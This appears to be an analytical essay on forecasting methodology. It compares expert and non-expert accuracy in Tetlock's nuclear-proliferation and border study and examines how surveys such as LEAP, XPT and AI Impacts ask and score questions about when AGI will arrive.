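In 1988, participants counted as proliferation experts if they said that much of their career had involved studying nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation, and four qualified. In 1997, participants rated their own expertise on a five-point scale and were told to choose the top two points only if they had written on the subject. Eleven qualified as experts on proliferation and nine on borders, and someone could be an expert on both. The non-experts were highly educated generalists, so we can learn little from the results about superforecasters or the general public.

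The table shows average Brier scores. The baseline assigns every case a probability equal to the proportion of cases that actually changed, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject | Years ahead | Cases that changed | Baseline | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
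| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Experts were clearly more accurate than non-experts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts, so they weren't simply predicting proliferation everywhere.

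Accuracy fell about two and a half times faster for borders than for nuclear weapons, partly because more borders changed as time went on, which makes Brier scores worse. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to commentators, uses a measure that doesn't depend on how many cases changed. It is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case that changed than to one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, the score on proliferation fell from 0.98 to 0.97 for experts and from 0.93 to 0.89 for non-experts. For borders it fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The proliferation experts' lead therefore grew with distance, the opposite of what one would expect if expert knowledge always went out of date.

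The statistical evidence for the experts' lead is weaker than the sample size suggests. Tetlock and colleagues tested that lead on 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon, but only ten involved a country going nuclear. Those ten came from three countries, and five of them from Pakistan. Pakistan's tests also followed India's in the same year, so the experts' success in spotting proliferators may amount to two or three correct judgments.

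### Why expertise helped with bombs and not with borders

In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues favour the political scientist Daniel Treisman's suggestion that expertise helps most when the causes of an event are moderately regular. Non-experts will also get the answer right if the causes are very regular, and nobody will if they are very irregular. A government that wants a nuclear weapon needs certain materials, engineers and political conditions, and a specialist can check for each, whereas borders change for many local reasons. Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, adds that proliferation is technical enough for a well-informed newspaper reader to miss important points. He thinks non-experts overestimate how easy it is to build a bomb.

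Another commentator, Solingen, suggests that the non-experts relied on a then-popular theory that countries in a dangerous world will eventually want their own nuclear weapons. The forecasts give this some support, since non-experts gave higher probabilities than experts to six of the eight countries that were long-run risks under the theory but did not go nuclear. The non-experts may have shared this error because they lacked specialist training, although people usually worry that such training causes shared errors.

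### Would a mixed panel have done better?

Tetlock and colleagues scored the two groups separately and published no score for a mixed forecast. But their reply gives each group's average 25-year forecast for 11 countries, which is enough for a rough calculation. The first six rows show the countries where the groups' forecasts mattered most, and the last row covers all 11.

| Country | Went nuclear? | Experts | Non-experts | 50/50 mix |
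|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% | 64.5% |
| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% | 62% |
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% | 61% |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% | 49% |
| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% | 43% |
| Saudi Arabia | No | 6% | 14% | 10% |
| Mean Brier score | | 0.059 | 0.108 | 0.080 |

The mix was about 36% worse than the experts alone, even though it combined 47 sets of forecasts and the experts' average only 15. In the earlier notation, *k* was about 1.36 and *r* about 0.96, so the best weight for the non-experts was zero. Including them improved the forecast only for Iran and, very slightly, Germany. The calculation is approximate because the averages pool the 1988 and 1997 answers, but the gap is large.

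For border changes, however, Tetlock and colleagues found that the non-experts' average forecast was slightly better than the experts', so a 50/50 average of the two would also have beaten the experts alone. The improvement may have been small, because both groups underestimated the rate of border changes over 25 years by about three or four percentage points.

The researchers also repeatedly drew panels of different sizes from within each group and compared a simple average of their forecasts with a formula that estimates how much separate information each forecaster has. Given enough forecasts, the formula did best over 5 and 10 years, but the simple average was slightly better over 25. Their explanation is that specialised information matters over shorter periods, while disagreements about the distant future are mostly noise. Averaging also helped most at 25 years. Noise shrinks as a panel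 grows, whether the extra members are experts or not, so this supports larger panels for AI timelines more directly than it supports mixed ones.

### What Tetlock and colleagues say about the limits

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the study. The samples were small, and the measures of expertise were crude. Forecasters had about a minute per country. They could choose only multiples of 10%, so someone who thought a country had a 4% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons had to answer zero. Zero made up 65% of answers.

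The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance. They say that any long-range predictability they found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They can also score forecasts only against the history that happened. The experts' lead would have grown slightly if Iran had gone nuclear, and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

In 1997, proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and non-experts put it at 13%. The experts scored better because no nuclear weapons were used, but the ranking would have reversed if any had been used by 2007. A group that thinks a disaster is unlikely will usually look more accurate until the disaster happens, and the same is true of forecasts of an AI catastrophe.

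Tetlock and colleagues suggest using a logarithmic score for such questions, because it penalizes forecasters more than the Brier score does for giving a tiny probability to something that happens. Suppose one forecaster says 1%, another says 10%, and the event occurs. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.81, while their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3.

### How risk adds up over time

Long-range forecasters also need to understand how a small yearly risk accumulates. If an event has a probability *f* in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is

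1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, which compounds to 63.4% over a century. Someone who adds the yearly risks gets 100%, and someone who averages them gets 1%.

For the 1997 forecasts of nuclear war, the table compares each group's average answers with what its ten-year figure would imply if the risk stayed constant.

| Years ahead | Experts | Constant risk implies | Non-experts | Constant risk implies |
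|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The experts' answers are close to consistent with a constant risk, while the non-experts' answers rise much too slowly. Tetlock and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the questions on nuclear proliferation and borders. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more raised it too little for longer periods, and the proliferation experts came closest to the constant-risk formula.

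Disagreement within a group can produce the same pattern even if every member gets the arithmetic right. Suppose one person thinks the risk is 2% per decade and another thinks it is 24%. Their average for the first decade is 13%. Over a century, their estimates should be 18% and 94%, which average 56%, well below the 75% that a constant 13% per decade would imply. Mixed panels often contain such disagreement, so an organiser should check each member's answers for consistency before combining them.

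The yearly chance of AGI arriving is unlikely to stay constant. If it did, a panellist who gives a 10% chance of AGI within five years would give 19% for ten years and 41% for 25. She might reasonably go higher because research and investment build on earlier work, or stay lower if she thinks current methods will either succeed soon or stall. But if she gives 10%, 11% and 12%, the organiser should ask why she thinks AGI is so much less likely to arrive after the first five years than during them.

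### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs in the XPT

If accuracy carried over from short to long horizons, an organiser could give the best short-run forecasters more weight on long-run questions. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The accuracy scores therefore give little reason to side with either the worried experts or the sceptical superforecasters.

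Forecasting skill could still carry over despite this result. FRI could compare short-run accuracy only with long-run beliefs, because nobody knows yet which of those beliefs are accurate. Suppose that skill does carry over, the true risk of some event is 5%, and poor forecasters are as likely to guess too high as too low. Good and poor forecasters could then have the same median estimate, with no correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs. The good forecasters' estimates would differ only in being closer together.

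Luck may also make a real relationship look weaker than it is. If all 169 participants answered, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.15 to 0.15. If luck also caused 70% of the variation in the short-run scores, the correlation between long-run beliefs and actual skill could be as high as 0.28. In addition, many of the 38 questions were not about AI. The result is good evidence against a strong and simple link between these scores and beliefs about risk, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

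When more of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, FRI will be able to run a better test by checking whether people who were accurate over the first three years were also accurate over eight. One of those questions is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

In the 25-year study, the group that was more accurate on nuclear weapons at five years was also more accurate at 25, which is some direct evidence that short-range accuracy carries over to longer forecasts. But those forecasters were answering the same question at both horizons, so the result supports testing panellists on AI questions a few years ahead rather than relying on their records in other subjects.

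### Is AI a slow variable or a fast trend?

Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects in which between 5% and 25% of cases would change over 25 years. AI test scores change much faster. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 94% in about two years. In the nuclear study, a forecast of no change would have scored 0.12 at 25 years, not far behind the non-experts' 0.08. The same forecast for FrontierMath would have been almost completely wrong.

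The arrival of AGI would be a single event, so a panel that predicts every year that it won't happen in the next 12 months could be right for a long time and then badly wrong once, as nuclear experts who predicted no war would have been if one had broken out. But AGI's arrival probably depends on computing power, investment and research methods, some of which have followed fairly regular trends.

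Over a year or two, AI milestones seem to fit Treisman's account of where expertise helps, because the trends are regular but it takes some knowledge to see which ones matter. This would explain the experts' lead over superforecasters on the XPT's four AI milestones. In the 25-year study, accuracy lasted longer on the subject where experts had an early lead. If AI followed that pattern, experts would also be better at forecasting AGI.

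There are two reasons to doubt this. The pattern comes from only two subjects, and the AI experts' lead was less impressive than the proliferation experts' lead. The proliferation experts gave an average probability of 58% to the changes that happened within five years, while the AI experts' average for the four milestones was only about 25%.

AGI also lacks the features that Treisman thinks made proliferation predictable. Several countries had already built nuclear weapons by 1988, so specialists knew what building them required. Nobody has built AGI, and researchers disagree about what is missing. In this respect, an AGI forecast for 2050 is more like a forecast about borders, where specialists had no advantage and adding well-educated generalists did no harm.

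An organiser can learn which comparison is closer before 2050 by asking both groups the same AI questions at horizons of one, three and five years and measuring how the gap in accuracy changes. If the experts' lead grows with the horizon, as it did on nuclear weapons, she should be wary of diluting their AGI forecasts. If it shrinks towards zero, she risks less by adding skilled generalists.

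## How AGI-date questions are asked and scored before the answer is known

An organiser must ask experts and non-experts the same question to find out whether they disagree about AGI. In spring 2026, experts and superforecasters on LEAP gave median dates only three years apart for the same AGI question. In another recent survey, AI researchers gave dates 56 years apart for two questions that sound almost identical.

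### What LEAP's AGI dates mean

The LEAP question had two parts. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expect this to happen, assuming that it does. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, judged by human performance in 2025.
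- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance before 2100. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The experts' median forecast of 2050 is conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. The chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, not the 50% that readers could easily infer from the phrase "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" in FRI's heading for this result. The same calculation works for the other years FRI reports for experts.

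| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' overall chance reaches 50% when their conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between their figures for 2050 and 2065. Linear interpolation puts their unconditional median at about 2057. For superforecasters, the overall chance is about 40% by 2047.

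These figures are approximate because medians across people don't multiply exactly. Here are three invented panellists:

| Panellist | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median panellist's overall chance is 30%. FRI could avoid this mismatch by multiplying each person's own answers and then taking the median.

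The panel's role as judge also affects the forecast dates. A panellist who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2050. Such an argument seems likely because critics need only one office job in which the best professionals still outperform the AI. LEAP may have different members or none by 2050, so panellists also have to guess who will be voting.

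A footnote in FRI's post describes the question differently, as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Beating the best human is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but the footnote doesn't require success in every occupation and sets no limit on cost. Because the definitions differ, it helps to quote the full one alongside the 2050 figure.

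### Two names for nearly the same thing

AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

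One question is about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The other is about "full automation of labour", meaning machines could do the same for every occupation. The table shows when the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio, and the earlier ones from AI Impacts and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts.

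| Survey taken | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet respondents to the 2023 survey gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. *AI Impacts Survey*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes a passage in which the survey's researchers are also puzzled by this gap. The post asks whether respondents really expect people to have such machines and then "effectively sit on that for several generations".

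AI Impacts asks when full automation will become feasible, not when employers will adopt it. The review of AGI forecasts says that full automation also requires economic deployment, which could explain a delay if respondents were thinking about adoption anyway. Respondents may also have pictured a very capable computer when they read "every task", but surgeons, plumbers and nursery teachers when they read "every occupation". Their date for "every occupation" would then depend on the hardest job they could think of.

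The 2024 survey contains a similar puzzle. The median date for AI solving a famous unsolved maths problem, which Todd gives as about 2054, is 12 years later than the date for machines outperforming people at every task. AI Impacts may have combined the answers to the two questions differently, and most human workers could not solve a Millennium Prize Problem. Still, it is hard to see why a machine that outperformed mathematicians at all their work would need another decade to solve a problem of the kind they work on.

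The gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations has halved since 2022, but is still far larger than the three-year gap between LEAP's experts and superforecasters. If AI Impacts had asked researchers about occupations and someone else had asked generalists about tasks, the generalists would have seemed to expect AGI half a century sooner, even if both groups held the same views.

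### Asking for years or for probabilities

AI Impacts also varies the form of the question. Half of the respondents give the number of years until the chance of high-level machine intelligence reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance that it will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with consistent beliefs would give answers that fit the same probability curve either way.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that researchers in the 2016 survey gave different forecasts depending on how the question was asked. They gave a median answer of 40 years when asked how long it would take for the chance to reach 50%, but a median of only 30% when asked for the chance within 40 years. People consistently gave later forecasts when they had to state a probability for a fixed date, perhaps because naming the date makes them consider that nothing may have happened by then.

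The second format also leaves the analyst more to estimate. Suppose a researcher gives a 5% chance within 10 years, 15% within 20 and 30% within 40. She hasn't said when the chance reaches 50%, so the analyst has to fit a curve to her answers and extend it. AI Impacts uses gamma curves. One gamma curve matches her 40-year answer, comes within five percentage points of the other two, and reaches 50% after about 61 years. Another fits about equally well and reaches 50% after about 78 years.

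AI Impacts then averages everyone's curves, and this choice affects the date too. For example, three researchers might give high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 10, 20 and 200 years, respectively. If each expects the same chance of arrival every year, given that it hasn't already arrived, their forecasts follow one kind of gamma curve, and the average curve reaches 50% after about 25 years. The median of their three dates is 20 years, and the mean is 77.

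AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* examines these choices for the 2023 survey and advises against reporting only the median year. It suggests saying that AI experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. This 55-year range is harder to quote than a single date, but it better reflects the respondents' uncertainty.

Changes in wording also make it hard to compare surveys over time. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), a 2019 follow-up changed many of the questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence, and much of its data is not directly comparable. AI Impacts kept most questions identical in its 2022 and 2023 surveys, so wording is unlikely to explain the 13-year fall in the date for "every task" between them. However, the 2023 survey drew on six venues instead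 of two.

### Comparing LEAP with AI Impacts

AI Impacts' 2042 and the LEAP superforecasters' 2047 are answers to different questions, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show that AI researchers expect faster progress than superforecasters do. AI Impacts fits gamma curves, which eventually reach 100%, and so assumes that the technology will arrive at some point. Its 2042 is the date by which the overall chance reaches 50%. LEAP's 2047 is the median among futures in which the panel agrees before 2100.

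The closest LEAP equivalent to AI Impacts' 2042 is the experts' unconditional median of about 2057, which is 15 years later. LEAP's definition should have led to an earlier date, because it excludes physical work and lets machines cost five times as much as people, while AI Impacts' definition includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. LEAP's experts also answered more than a year later, after a period of rapid progress that should have made their date earlier still.

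LEAP requires a majority of panellists to agree and the system to be commercially available, which may account for some of this. The two projects also recruited different people. Nobody can tell how much each difference matters without giving one group both questions. Comparing groups within LEAP avoids this problem because its experts and superforecasters answered identical questions in the same weeks.

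### Whether wording affects the public more

Before surveys like these, researchers compared experts and non-experts by collecting published predictions. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some dating back to the 1950s. Experts' and non-experts' dates looked much alike, and over a third of all the predictions had human-level AI arriving 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

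This result is mainly of historical interest. The forecasters had not answered a common question, so each could mean something different by AI, and the differing definitions could have hidden real disagreement. Using a single category for experts had also hidden differences between groups. When AI Impacts later divided up a version of the same collection, researchers who worked specifically on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, and people outside the field expected it later.

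Question wording affects the public's answers. Grace reported that online workers, like the AI researchers, gave later forecasts when asked for probabilities instead of years. FRI found a much larger effect in a survey about human extinction. The public's median estimate was 5% when respondents answered as a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events.

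This doesn't show that the public is more sensitive than experts to how a question is asked. The extinction survey involved very small probabilities, which are hard to express as percentages, and respondents may have inferred from the examples what sort of answer FRI expected. AI researchers' dates also shifted by decades when AI Impacts replaced "tasks" with "occupations". A proper test would randomly assign two versions of an AGI question within each group and compare how far the medians move. The evidence so far includes no such test, so a difference between experts and the public on an unfamiliar question could partly reflect how each group interprets it.

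### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

One LEAP question from 2025 confused even the people who wrote it. FRI described three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and independently develops new cures for cancer. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. FRI then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the general level of AI progress.

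The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. FRI's report first presented this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard noticed the mistake, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed that FRI had mixed up three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress? The main text presented the answers this way.
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice? A footnote described the question roughly like this.
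- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"? This is what panellists were actually asked to forecast.

Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't, since some people will be easily impressed. LEAP scores the question by squared error, so her best answer is her average expectation:

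0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

If FRI scored the question by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two results. (The example is a slightly simplified version of titotal's.)

If every expert had the same expectations about the panel and answered the question exactly as written, working backwards from an average answer of 23% would give only about a 4% chance of rapid progress. If they misread it as a question about AI progress, 23% would be their estimate of that chance. The published figure is compatible with either reading.

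Some panellists misread the question. titotal reports that David Mathers, a superforecaster, admitted to doing so, which suggests that a good record does little to stop forecasters from misreading a confusing question. The question was three and a half pages long, most of which described the scenarios, and it didn't end with a reminder of what FRI was asking.

FRI corrected the report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It also defended asking about the panel. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but FRI can count the panellists' votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger of FRI gave the example of Bob, a panellist who will call progress "rapid" whatever happens. Asking Bob how his colleagues will vote gives FRI something more useful than his own fixed opinion, and lets it reward him for being right.

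But Bob's single number mixes his view of AI with his view of the panel. As titotal points out, someone who expects a perfectly reliable panel and someone who expects panellists to choose at random could give the same answer for different reasons. titotal suggests asking people directly how likely each scenario is, and separately asking a question about the panel that FRI can score. This seems the best solution, because FRI would get both the opinion that readers care about and a forecast it can check.

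The error affected one of the report's 18 questions, and titotal agrees with Karger that it doesn't undermine the other results. But it does matter for comparisons between groups. If experts mostly answered the question as written while the public answered the simpler one, the difference between their averages would be weak evidence of which group expects faster progress.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), Bouchard also argues that offering the slow scenario as the slowest option may lead people to expect more progress than they otherwise would. Even that scenario is ambitious, with robots in some homes that can make coffee and load a dishwasher by the end of 2030. Panellists who expect less can still choose "slow" as the closest match, but the options could shift their idea of what is normal. FRI could test this by also showing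 a slower scenario to a random half of the panel.

LEAP's 2026 AGI question is clearer because forecasters estimate the probability of a majority vote rather than the size of the vote. But their answers still reflect their beliefs about the panel as well as about AI.

### Rewarding people for predicting each other

An organiser who wants to pay for AGI forecasts before the outcome is known can also score people on how well they predict other panellists' forecasts. In 2021, Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed a method for this called reciprocal scoring. The organiser divides forecasters into groups, asks each person to predict another group's median forecast, and pays them according to how close they get.

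The method relies on forecasters expecting the other group to be competent and serious about the question. If a forecaster finds an argument for a later AGI date convincing, she should expect the other group to find it convincing too. Her best prediction of that group's median will therefore be close to her own best estimate, which gives her a reason to research the subject. When Karger and his co-authors tried the method on questions that did resolve, it improved accuracy about as much as paying forecasters directly for accuracy.

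Asking respondents what other people will say may also make their answers more honest. A commenter on titotal's post notes that researchers often use such questions when respondents might want to give a socially acceptable answer. An AI researcher who wants to reassure the public has less reason to distort her prediction of her colleagues' answers than her own forecast.

For AGI, though, the method can reward a shared mistake. Suppose two groups have read the same surveys and both have a median of 2050. A member who predicts 2050 immediately gets a perfect score, and she keeps the money even if AGI arrives in 2035. A member who predicted 2035 for good reasons would have received one of the worst scores, although forecasts like hers can cancel the others' errors.

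This problem is worse if the forecaster has private information. An engineer who has seen an unpublished result knows that the other group hasn't, so she can best predict their median by ignoring it. In the experiments on resolved questions, much of the useful evidence was public, and forecasters could expect others to find it.

Mixed panels raise a further problem because the two groups may understand each other's reasons and still disagree. On the XPT's question about human extinction from AI, an expert paid to predict the superforecasters' median should answer 0.38%, even if she is certain that they are wrong, and a superforecaster paid to predict the experts' median should answer 3%. If the organiser treated these predictions as beliefs, each group would appear to hold the other's view. The organiser could instead mix experts and superforecasters within each group, but would then be paying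 people for knowing the combined median.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017, Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed asking each person to answer a question and to predict how many others will give each answer. The organiser then chooses the answer that is more common than people predicted, even if only a minority gave it.

Suppose 100 panellists predict whether an AI system will pass a certain test by the end of next year. Thirty-five have tried a new model and know it is close to passing.

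| Group | Members | Answer | Average prediction of the "yes" share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have tried the model | 35 | Yes | 30% |
| Have not | 65 | No | 10% |

The average predicted share for "yes" is 0.35 × 30% + 0.65 × 10% = 17%. The actual share is 35%, so "yes" is surprisingly popular and the method chooses it, although a majority vote would choose "no". The method assumes that people with unusual knowledge expect to be outnumbered because they know most people lack it, while the others don't realise that an informed minority exists.

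Prelec and his co-authors found that the method made fewer errors than majority voting on questions such as whether a named city is the capital of its US state. Some respondents knew the answers to those questions, but nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so a minority may differ from the rest because its members share a theory.

The method would still choose "yes" if the 35 people in the table had never seen a new model but belonged to an online community convinced that AI will soon transform the world. The numbers would be the same as before if they predicted a 30% share for "yes", knowing that outsiders disagree, and the outsiders, who know little about the community, predicted 10%. The result would show that the belief is more widespread than most panellists realised, which is evidence of truth only if the people who hold it have better information.

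Paying forecasters would make this worse. Prelec had earlier proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring system that pays people partly for giving answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. On an AGI question, members of a large group that shares an opinion could earn money because outsiders underestimated the group's size.

The result also depends on whom the organiser invites. If the predictions in the table stay the same, "yes" is surprisingly popular only when its supporters make up more than 12.5% of the panel. If 15 of 100 panellists support "yes", the actual share is 15% and the predicted share is 13%, so the method gives "yes". If only ten do, the shares are 10% and 12%, and it gives "no". Adding members of the public to an expert panel could therefore reverse the answer without anyone changing their mind. The organiser should tell panellists who else is taking part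 so that they can adjust their predictions.

She can test both methods on AI milestones that will resolve within a year or two, by checking whether the people who score well on predicting each other also turn out to be accurate. A good result would support using the methods on similar questions, but less strongly on AGI, where no panellist has inside information.
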